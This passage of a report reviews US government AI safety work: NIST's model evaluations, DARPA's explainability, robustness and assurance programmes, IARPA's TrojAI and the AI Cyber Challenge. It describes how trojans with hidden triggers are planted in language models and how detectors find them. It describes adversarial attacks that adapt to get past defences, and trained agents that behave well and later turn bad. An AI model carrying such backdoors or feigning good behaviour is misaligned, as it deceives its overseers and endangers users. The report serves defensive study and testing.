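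The Institute replies that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science benchmark, so it is unlikely that the staff had set the model up badly. It gave equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This is defensible, but giving mathematics more weight would have narrowed the gap.

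The Institute built PortBench and keeps it private, so DeepSeek can't have trained its model on the answers. The secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the questions, and both points apply to NIST's other secret tests. The Institute has said it will describe PortBench in detail later.

The Institute reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met the Institute's criteria for a fair price comparison. The Institute's decision to publish a result unfavorable to American companies counts against the suspicion that its staff report only what the Commerce Secretary would like to hear.

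For safeguards, such an evaluation is mainly useful as a warning. If the eight-month gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model today will, in about eight months, be available to anyone who can run a Chinese one. American companies can restrict their own models, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Defenders would have those months to repair software or screen orders for dangerous materials.

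### Flaws missed and results withheld

A list of repaired flaws does not show how many remain, but testers could estimate the number with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's staff find 20 flaws and the Institute, working separately, finds 10, of which four are on both lists. The company has then found 40% of the flaws the Institute found. If it had found the same share of all flaws, there would be 50 in total. The company's 20 and the Institute's six new ones make 26, so 24 would still be undiscovered.

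That number would probably be too low, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws. The method also requires the teams to work independently, which conflicts with how the companies want to cooperate. Anthropic gave the government testers its list of known vulnerabilities so they would not waste time rediscovering them. This is sensible for finding new flaws quickly, but it removes the overlap needed to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. A company could instead withhold the list for the first week of a test and then share it.

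The larger gap is in what the Institute publishes. The two joint tests and the two DeepSeek evaluations make up less than a tenth of its total of more than 40, even if all four count towards it. The Institute has good reasons to withhold some details, since a working jailbreak helps attackers and a report on an unreleased model would expose a company's plans. It could still publish how many flaws it reported, how serious they were, and how many days each took to fix, without describing any of them. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also argues for more openness. It argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions when they could ask for evidence that can be checked.

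## DARPA's research programmes on explainable, robust and assured AI

The Institute's staff can test only safeguards that already exist, while DARPA funds research that may produce new ones. DARPA's older programmes are the main evidence of what this research has led to, because the current ones have goals, contracts and schedules but few published results.

### XAI: explanations for users

DARPA conceived its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, XAI, in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021. Machine-learning systems had become very good at some tasks but could not explain their decisions. David Gunning, the programme manager, listed the questions that users would want such a system to answer, including why it had not done something else, when it fails, and how to correct an error (Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*).

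According to Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for bids set two challenge problems, data analysis and autonomy. An analyst might want to know why software picked one photograph out of thousands, and a drone operator might want to know why the drone changed course. Most of the funded teams developed models that were easier to explain, along with interfaces to present the explanations. A separate part of the programme covered the psychology of effective explanations.

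Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the goal as systems that users can understand and "appropriately trust". The word "appropriately" matters because users can trust a system too much. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 (the figures are invented). A user who always accepts its advice gets 80 right. If explanations help the user correct ten of the 20 errors, but the user also wrongly overrules the system five times, the score rises to 85. If the explanations are so persuasive that the user stops overruling the system, the score falls back to 80. The user now trusts the system more, so a funder who measured only trust would count this as progress.

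When the programme ended, its managers reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues). Two of the four authors worked for DARPA, so the review was partly a funder's judgement of its own programme. Some of the expertise has carried over to later work. The software company Kitware, in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), cites its experience on DARPA's explainable AI programmes as a qualification for testing AI under a newer DARPA programme.

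XAI judged explanations largely by how useful they were to people. An explanation can help an analyst catch errors without accurately describing what the model computes internally. Someone looking for a hidden dangerous behaviour needs an accurate description, because the behaviour may never have appeared in any decision that a user asked about.

### GARD: attackers who adapt

DARPA started Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD, in 2019. The standard example of such deception was a slightly altered stop sign that a person would still recognise but a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific, predefined attacks, and wanted a new generation of defences that would work against a broader range.

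The weakness of the older defences follows from how attackers work. Let *f* be an image classifier, *x* a picture and *y* its correct label. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier's error *L* as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with the size of δ at most ε.

An attacker with access to the classifier's internals calculates how changing each pixel affects the error, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats.

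A typical defence first cleans the picture with a step *g*, such as blurring. The old δ often stops working because the attacker calculated it for *f* alone, so a researcher who tests only that δ will report a success. But an attacker who knows about *g* can maximise *L*(*f*(*g*(*x* + δ)), *y*) instead. Even if *g* hides how the error responds to each pixel, the attacker can often replace it with a smooth approximation. Many published defences failed in this way because they stopped one method of causing an error but left the model open to others.

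Language models have the same problem, as the Institute's hijacking experiments showed.

GARD's most lasting product may be its testing tools. Its researchers released Armory, a virtual platform for trying defences against known attacks in realistic scenarios, which users can change to see whether a defence still works. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library (DARPA, 2021). Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, argued for making the tools public by comparing AI security to cryptography, where systems had improved because anyone could try to break them (MeriTalk). Shared tools save each laboratory from building its own tests, but a defence that passes Armory's tests has been shown to work only against known attacks.

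GARD also looked for theory that would explain which properties make a system robust, as DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) describes. The most ambitious form of such theory is a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can succeed. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If a share *p* of the noisy copies get that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

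*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.32, on a scale where each colour value in the picture runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows each value to change by about a fifth of one step on the usual 256-step scale. The proof holds against every attacker, including ones who know the defence, but a sticker on a stop sign changes the picture far more than this.

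Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said the agency had given the defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. This counts as a transition by DARPA's definition. There would be stronger evidence that the tools work as a safeguard if the Pentagon also reported how many systems use them and how many attacks on those systems now fail.

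### TrojAI: hidden triggers and an independent tester

Attackers of the kind GARD addresses exploit weaknesses that a model already has, but an attacker can also plant one. Suppose a contractor training a model to read road signs adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker and labels them as speed limits. The model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so the buyer finds nothing wrong when testing it. Anyone can then make the model read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting a yellow sticker on it. The hidden behaviour is called a trojan or backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger.

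The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies much as DARPA does for the military, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), work began in 2020 with the goal of detecting trojans in finished models, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to removing them. The report lists four teams, named after Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, with researchers from universities including Purdue and Indiana.

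NIST ran TrojAI's independent tests, with help from two university-run laboratories and Sandia National Laboratories. This makes TrojAI the closest precedent for pairing DARPA with the Institute, although the NIST staff began the work before the Institute existed. The testers produced 19,264 models, about half with trojans, ranging from tiny malware detectors to language models with nine billion parameters.

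In each round of testing, NIST published some models for practice and kept others secret. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on a virtual computer with no network connection. It then posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The researchers never saw the secret models, so they couldn't solve the cases by hand. But they could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might gradually tune a detector to the secret set by watching their scores. To catch this, the testers kept a further set of models in reserve for most rounds.

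The first scoring rule heavily penalised detectors that were confident and wrong. A detector that gave a clean model a 90% chance of containing a trojan received a penalty of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, and one that was certain received an infinite penalty. Teams spent considerable time adjusting or capping their probabilities, which did not help them find more trojans. The programme then switched its main measure to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A measurement agency is better placed to find and correct this kind of mistake than a competing research team, which has an incentive to exploit it.

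### How well the detectors worked

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off a trojan if the model had one. It takes much more computing but handled larger models better. The table gives the best trigger-inversion score that Reese and colleagues list for some of the rounds.

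| Type of model and date of round | Secret test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of sentiment in text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Text summarisers, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
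| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from a test of only 12 models, which is too few to distinguish a perfect detector from a good one. The score is still very unlikely to be luck. If six of the models had trojans, a detector that guessed at random would rank all 12 correctly about once in 924 tries.

One of the winning methods, BAIT, came from researchers at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts. The trojans in that round made a language model produce a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words. A model that has memorised such a sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of the sentence and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. It searches for the sentence rather than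 the trigger because the trigger could be almost anything. On a larger set of 125 models, including three that the researchers had modified through OpenAI's commercial service, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98. Older methods that the researchers adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

BAIT depends on the trojan producing a fixed sentence, so it would probably miss one that made a coding assistant write insecure software, because the text would differ each time. An attacker can also plant a trojan that works only some of the time, which is still useful if the attacker can try it repeatedly. The testers ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 language models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case performance dropped to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round with smaller language models, the same change had reduced most detectors' performance only slightly.

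The way the testers planted a trojan also affected how easy it was to find. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a language model's internal activity. The probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted sentence had always come straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. A real attacker would choose whatever was harder to detect, so probes that score well on the testers' trojans may not do as well on an attacker's.

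Clean models also caused false alarms throughout the programme because some contained "natural trojans", shortcuts learned in training that an attacker can exploit much like a trojan. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A detector built to find sabotage may therefore also find ordinary safety flaws.

The testers also looked for a "treacherous turn", which AI safety researchers fear, where an agent behaves well at first and badly later. They built simulated environments that rewarded this behaviour. No agent developed it on its own, but the testers could easily train agents to do it. The experiments used simple settings and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, so the result does not rule out such behaviour in much more capable systems.

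### Removing a trojan

A buyer who suspects a trojan can reject the model or try to repair it. A repair that removes the trojan but ruins the model is useless, so TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of successful attacks eliminated) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before).

A repair that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. In tests on image classifiers, deleting some of a model's connections scored 0.52. An SRI method compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrects anything suspicious. It scored 0.97 in the results table, though the accompanying text gives 0.94.

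Even so, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. A defender can't be sure that nothing remains. They also warn that attackers who adapt can easily defeat makeshift defences, as happened with many of the older defences against altered pictures. They advise organisations to rely on several layers of defence, including checks on where a model came from and monitoring while it runs.

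### What the pairing with NIST achieved

TrojAI successfully separated the teams that built detectors from those that tested them, which produced comparable scores over more than four years and exposed weaknesses that a research team might have left out of its own paper. NIST's analysts found that many detectors were sensitive to details such as how long the testers had trained a model, so the teams had partly been fitting their detectors to the particulars of each test round. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which would have been hard to discover without a common tester.

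The arrangement was also slow to cover the models that people now worry about. TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the first round on them came 14 months later. Computing power was another limit. NIST's test machine started with six graphics processors and later had four newer ones with 40 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, a nine-billion-parameter model needs 18 gigabytes, so it fits on one of the newer processors. A trillion-parameter model would need about 50 of them just to hold it.

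Reese and colleagues say outside researchers used the public datasets, but the team had hoped for more engagement. They credit the programme with turning trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognised national security concern. This is the programme's own assessment, and companies and universities were also studying backdoors in those years. It is easier to credit IARPA and NIST with the datasets and the long record of blind tests, since no company had an obvious reason to train thousands of sabotaged models for its competitors to practise on.

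### AIQ: mathematics in place of quizzes

The first of DARPA's current programmes, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), also involves NIST. DARPA (2024) announced AIQ to develop mathematical ways of guaranteeing what generative AI can and can't do. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* argues against testing AI systems with quizzes designed for humans, because a system may answer differently when someone rewords a question.

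A conventional test already gives a limited guarantee. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its error rate on such questions is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee no longer holds when the questions change, as they will when a soldier or a doctor starts using the model. AIQ's researchers want to predict performance on new tasks from a theory of how the model works.

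DARPA divided the work between theorists and testers. The theorists try to predict the outputs of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and to prove limits on how wrong those predictions can be. Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to check the predictions on large datasets and full-scale models with a toolkit called MAGNET. Kitware proposes that developers and testers fill in an "evaluation card", a sort of contract stating what they claim about a system and under which conditions. Other work began when DARPA awarded a contract to SRI International on May 15, 2025 (SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025)).

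A year into the programme, its manager, Patrick Shafto, gave a talk called *Combining theory and benchmarks* at a workshop at a 2026 machine-learning conference. He said that there was still essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how a model would perform in use, and that he would point out promising directions. The workshop accepted more than 100 papers, according to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026*. That shows interest in the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone can guarantee how a frontier model will perform.

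Recent evidence suggests that the theory of transformers is still far from complete. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of several formal theories with experiments, and no single theory explained the pattern of successes and failures. Some of the theories simplify attention, the step in which a transformer weights the different parts of its input. They assume "hard" attention, which picks out particular positions, whereas a real transformer blends information from all of them. Under that assumption, a transformer should struggle to tell whether a string of digits contains more ones than zeros, but transformers managed it in the experiments.

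Another theory, C-RASP, does not account for how attention depends on content. It predicts that transformers will have difficulty with a task that requires following a chain of references through a text. But Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to do this task, and they also succeeded on texts longer than any in their training data.

In both cases the theory underestimated what the model could do. That is the dangerous kind of error in a safety guarantee, because a developer might conclude that a model can't do something harmful when it can. The experiments also help AIQ by identifying features that a better theory has to include.

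### SABER: attacking military AI in the field

Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER, has a more immediate aim. Researchers have known since 2014 that they can manipulate an AI system by controlling its input, but they have mostly shown this in laboratories. DARPA's *SABER* says that the risks to AI on the battlefield therefore remain largely unknown. For example, a patch that fools a camera in a laboratory might fail in rain, or it might work better than expected.

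SABER funds a model red team that can keep adding new techniques. Its targets are self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, while the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors because a printed pattern that deceives a camera may not affect lidar. DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an enemy gains from stealing the design. The Institute's tests of commercial models don't settle this, since the testers often had inside help.

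DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with a series of exercises, and set May 6, 2025, as the deadline for proposals. The contracts came much later:

- Lockheed Martin, $4.7 million, awarded on February 1, 2026, according to a notice copied by BidPulsar;
- BAE Systems, $3.9 million, reported that month in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026);
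- Kitware, $4 million over two years, which Kitware (2026) announced on May 4.

These three contracts total $12.6 million. Kitware's will run until about spring 2028, three years after DARPA invited proposals. By then, the military may already be using some of the systems that SABER was meant to examine before they were put into use.

SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants it to lead to red-teaming across the Defense Department. If it does, the military could find flaws before an enemy does, but someone else would have to fix them, because the programme asked for ways to generate new attacks and not for defences. Its results would also apply only indirectly to chatbots and coding agents, which have no cameras to attack.

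### CLARA: proofs inside the system

DARPA launched CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) in February 2026. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reported that, at the launch, DARPA criticised the industry's usual way of making AI reliable, which is to attach separate reasoning tools to a language model, because it thinks this gives weak assurance. CLARA's researchers are to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, the older branch of AI in which a program draws conclusions from explicit rules and can print a proof of each one.

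The programme manager, Benjamin Grosof, gives the example of a weapon system with a rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus (Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*). With explicit rules, an officer could read the steps that led to a decision, find the faulty rule and change it, instead of retraining a neural network with no guarantee of fixing the fault.

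Grosof supports his case for rules partly with a 2015 pilot study he co-wrote on checking compliance with a US banking regulation. He reports that the system was about 1,000 times as fast as the existing method and produced about a hundredth as many false alarms. The existing method was essentially manual, though. The regulation was also already a set of written rules, so checking compliance with it is a different kind of problem from recognising a bus in a smoky street.

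DARPA hopes to combine neural networks and rule-based reasoning from the start of training. In an existing system called DeepProbLog, a neural network identifies digits in images, the system applies probabilistic rules to compute an answer from them, and training uses errors in that answer to correct both the network and the rules. But reasoning about uncertain facts can require more computing than is possible. A full description of how 600 true-or-false statements depend on one another needs about 2^600 numbers, which is more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 61,440 numbers (60 × 2^10) are enough. This works only if the groups really are independent. If a shared cause links them, such as an enemy jamming several sensors at once, the conclusion may be wrong even if the proofs are valid.

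Grosof's targets are unusually specific. The table gives the main ones.

| What DARPA measures | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Every output verifiable | Every output verifiable |
| Error rate | No worse than the best existing system | No worse than the best existing system |
| Techniques joined | At least two | At least three |
| Computing time | Manageable growth when answering | Manageable growth when answering and training |
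| Training data | No target | Less than existing systems need |

"Manageable" here means that the computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem, so doubling the size multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor, such as four or eight.

Full verifiability without any loss of performance would be a major advance, but a proof could show only that the system applied the school-bus rule correctly to the objects it had identified. If the neural network mistook the bus for a truck, the proof would still hold and the weapon would fire. CLARA partly addresses this gap by also requiring its systems to make correct decisions more reliably than conventional ones in tests.

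Each award is worth up to $2 million across both phases, including any money the awardee must contribute (DARPA (2026)). The first phase lasts 15 months and the second lasts nine. A DARPA (2026) amendment moved the planned start to June 22, 2026, so the work should end around June 2028. The first-phase assessment is not due until well into 2027.

### Programme schedules and frontier models

Only part of this research has touched the kind of model that the Institute tests. The table summarises how close each programme has come.

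| Programme | Period | Closeness to frontier language models |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2017–2021 | Far: explained earlier kinds of system to their users |
| GARD | From 2019 | Mostly indirect: methods of testing and attacking |
| TrojAI | 2020 to final report in 2026 | Partial: language models of up to nine billion parameters |
| AIQ | Announced 2024, continuing | Direct in aim: theories of transformers |
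| SABER | Contracts from 2026 | Indirect: vehicles and aircraft |
| CLARA | 2026 to about 2028 | Possible: language models are one component it could use |

The programmes' slow pace is itself a problem. When IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2. By the time the programme held its first round on large language models, OpenAI had released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Reese and colleagues concede that models are growing faster than people can develop defences for them. If a developer releases a new leading model every six months, four will come out during a two-year programme such as CLARA.

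Part of the delay comes before the research starts. SABER's first known award came about nine months after the proposal deadline. DARPA planned to take two months for CLARA, which offers smaller sums through a quicker procedure. AI Forge, a newer DARPA programme, also shortens the research itself, with one-year projects.

DARPA defends longer programmes by arguing that their results can be used on more than one model. It promises that *CLARA* will provide a "highly reusable, scalable foundation", and a theorem about transformers would also apply to next year's transformers. SABER is meant to leave behind a team and a process that can incorporate new attacks, and GARD left behind a public testbed. On this view, a programme can finish too late to help with several generations of models and still help with later ones.

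TrojAI is the best test of this argument so far, and its results are mixed. Trigger inversion carried over from image classifiers to language models, but the detectors did not. Teams had to do substantial new work for each type of model, and BAIT succeeded by looking for something different from what the image detectors did. NIST, however, was able to use the same testing arrangement of sealed programs and secret models for images, text, malware and language models from 2020 to 2024. Measurement tools seem to stay useful for longer than the defences they measure.

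Mathematical results may last longest if their assumptions hold. A theory of transformers would lose much of its value if developers adopted a different design, and the experiments by Altabaa and colleagues show that some theories don't describe even today's transformers well.

Someone could now measure how quickly the detectors become outdated, because NIST required official TrojAI entries to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of models. A tester could take the winning programs from 2024, retrain them on trojaned versions of the best open-weight models of 2026, and see how much accuracy they lose.

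## The AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest for automated software repair

DARPA sometimes offers a prize for a result instead of paying chosen teams to pursue it. From 2023 to 2025 it ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, the government's agency for high-risk health research. Teams competed to build systems that find and fix security flaws in software without human help.

The contest protects ordinary software, such as the programs that hospitals and power companies depend on. It does not make AI models themselves safer or chatbots harder to jailbreak. It still matters for safeguards because attackers can use AI to find software flaws, and they can't exploit a flaw that someone has already repaired.

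### The rules

The targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Their maintainers, the people who look after them, are often few and unpaid. The organisers copied real projects, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, because a language model might have memorised a published flaw and its repair.

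Seven of the 42 entrants got through the semifinal in August 2024, and each won $2 million, according to DARPA (2024). The top three in the final won a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), puts the total prize money at $29.5 million.

The scored final began on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours, with 48 scored tasks. In 32 of them, a system received a recent change to a program and had six hours to find any flaw the change had introduced. In the other 16, it had 12 hours to search the whole program. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and its system had to handle up to eight tasks at once. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

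Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and members of several finalist teams, give the most detailed account of the contest in *SoK*. They say the organisers based each submission's points on how much of a developer's time it would save or waste.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
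| A correct verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| Linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

For inputs, patches and verdicts, a last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one. The organisers also reduced a system's score on each task if many of its submissions were wrong. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Both figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. The penalty is lenient, since few maintainers would keep reading reports from someone who was wrong half the time.

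### Results of the two rounds

The table combines figures from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and from programme manager Carney's award presentation in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. A flaw counts as found or patched if at least one team found or patched it.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
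| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so early reports give lower percentages.

The share of planted flaws that were patched rose by about 43 percentage points from the semifinal to the final. If the finalists had patched the same share of the flaws they found as the semifinalists did, they would still have patched 58% of all planted flaws. Roughly three-quarters of the increase therefore came from finding more flaws.

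However, the two rounds differed in difficulty. The semifinal used five software projects, and the final used 24 in its scored tasks. In the semifinal, a system got credit for a patch only if it had also produced an input that triggered the flaw. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final because it penalised systems that were good at patching but bad at finding flaws. The finalists also had three practice rounds and could use models that did not exist at the time of the semifinal, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Running the 2024 systems on the 2025 tasks would have shown how much of the gain came from the teams' own work.

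The next table gives each finalist's score and spending in the final, as Kim and colleagues reported them.

| Team | Score | Computing and model costs | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 3.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 5.5 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 6.6 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 2.0 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 2.4 |
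| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 2.6 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1.2 |

Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won by a wide margin. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. It had lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, so without that penalty, even under a lenient accuracy rule, it would have placed second and won $1.5 million more.

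DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task, which it compared with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. But DARPA counted any successful submission as a task, including an input that triggered a flaw or a verdict on a warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions. Zhang and colleagues found that Lacrosse had submitted more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw. If DARPA counted them all, they made up about half the total. The same spending works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that teams patched. These figures exclude the two years of work it took to build the systems.

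The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially announced 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that a security firm, Ada Logics, eventually reproduced 27 issues. Some were not security problems under the project's own rules, and maintainers had already fixed others. These flaws are better evidence of the systems' usefulness than the planted ones, because the organisers had not designed them to be findable.

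### How the systems worked

The main older tool was fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. A fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and alters it further. Fuzzing is fast and requires no understanding of the program, but it gets stuck when an input has to meet a strict condition. For example, if a program begins by decompressing a file, most random changes corrupt the compressed data, and the program rejects the file before reaching the flawed code.

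A language model can read the code, work out what input the program accepts and write a short script to produce it. Most finalists combined the two methods. When the model's input failed to trigger a flaw, the system passed that input to the fuzzer as a starting point. In three of the systems, the fuzzer also reported which code it had reached, so that the model could work on what had blocked the fuzzer.

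To patch a flaw, a system used a model to write a change to the code, rebuilt the program and reran the input that had triggered the flaw to check whether the program still crashed. Most systems also ran the project's own tests to check that the program still worked. If any step failed, the system ran the model again with the error message.

To measure what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws in a laboratory. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, 15 of which were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code, so the models helped most when the search was already narrowed.

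The teams disagreed about how much work to leave to the models. Team Atlanta ran several flaw-finding systems side by side and used eight patching agents, expecting each to succeed where others failed. Trail of Bits divided the work into small, fixed steps that cheaper models could handle. The scores don't show which approach was better, because much of the gap between teams came from crashes. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their progress stalled partway through, probably because Wireshark's compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard methods would have finished in the top three.

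Patching was harder than the contest scores indicate. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the triggering input for each of 63 planted flaws. For 53 of them, it produced a patch that passed every automatic check, but human experts judged 20 of those patches wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others changed what the program did in ways its tests did not cover. Even Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, two of the more accurate teams, had 16 to 21% of their patches rejected, so a maintainer who installed patches without reading them would eventually install a bad one.

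### From the contest to maintainers

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software so that anyone could use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026, *OSS-CRS*) examined all seven systems more than half a year after the final and found them largely unusable outside their original teams. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines.

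Chin and colleagues, who are mostly from Team Atlanta, built a common framework that runs such systems on one computer. Moving three of Atlantis's flaw-finding parts to it took between one and a little over four days of work each. With a limit of $50 for language models and 24 hours per project, the ported system found 10 new flaws in eight projects. Since the move took so little work, DARPA could probably have avoided the delay by requiring a version that ran on one machine. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, adopted the framework in April 2026 (Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

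DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million to reward finalists for using their systems on important real-world software. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. By the time the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, far more than $152, though the money also paid for dealing with the maintainers.

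The teams kept looking for flaws after the payments ended. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta used the new framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine. But the teams ran the systems themselves, and there is much less evidence that maintainers routinely use them to check new code.

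Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower still. Tyler Nighswander, a Theori researcher, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some thought their human security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices, but it had to build an entirely new system to analyse them.

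### What the contest added as general models improved

A general tool could already do much of the patching when the final took place. In the laboratory test, Claude Code, running a model from February 2025, correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws for about $120 in model costs. All seven contest systems together patched 43. The comparison favours Claude Code, which did not have to find the flaws or handle dozens of tasks at once.

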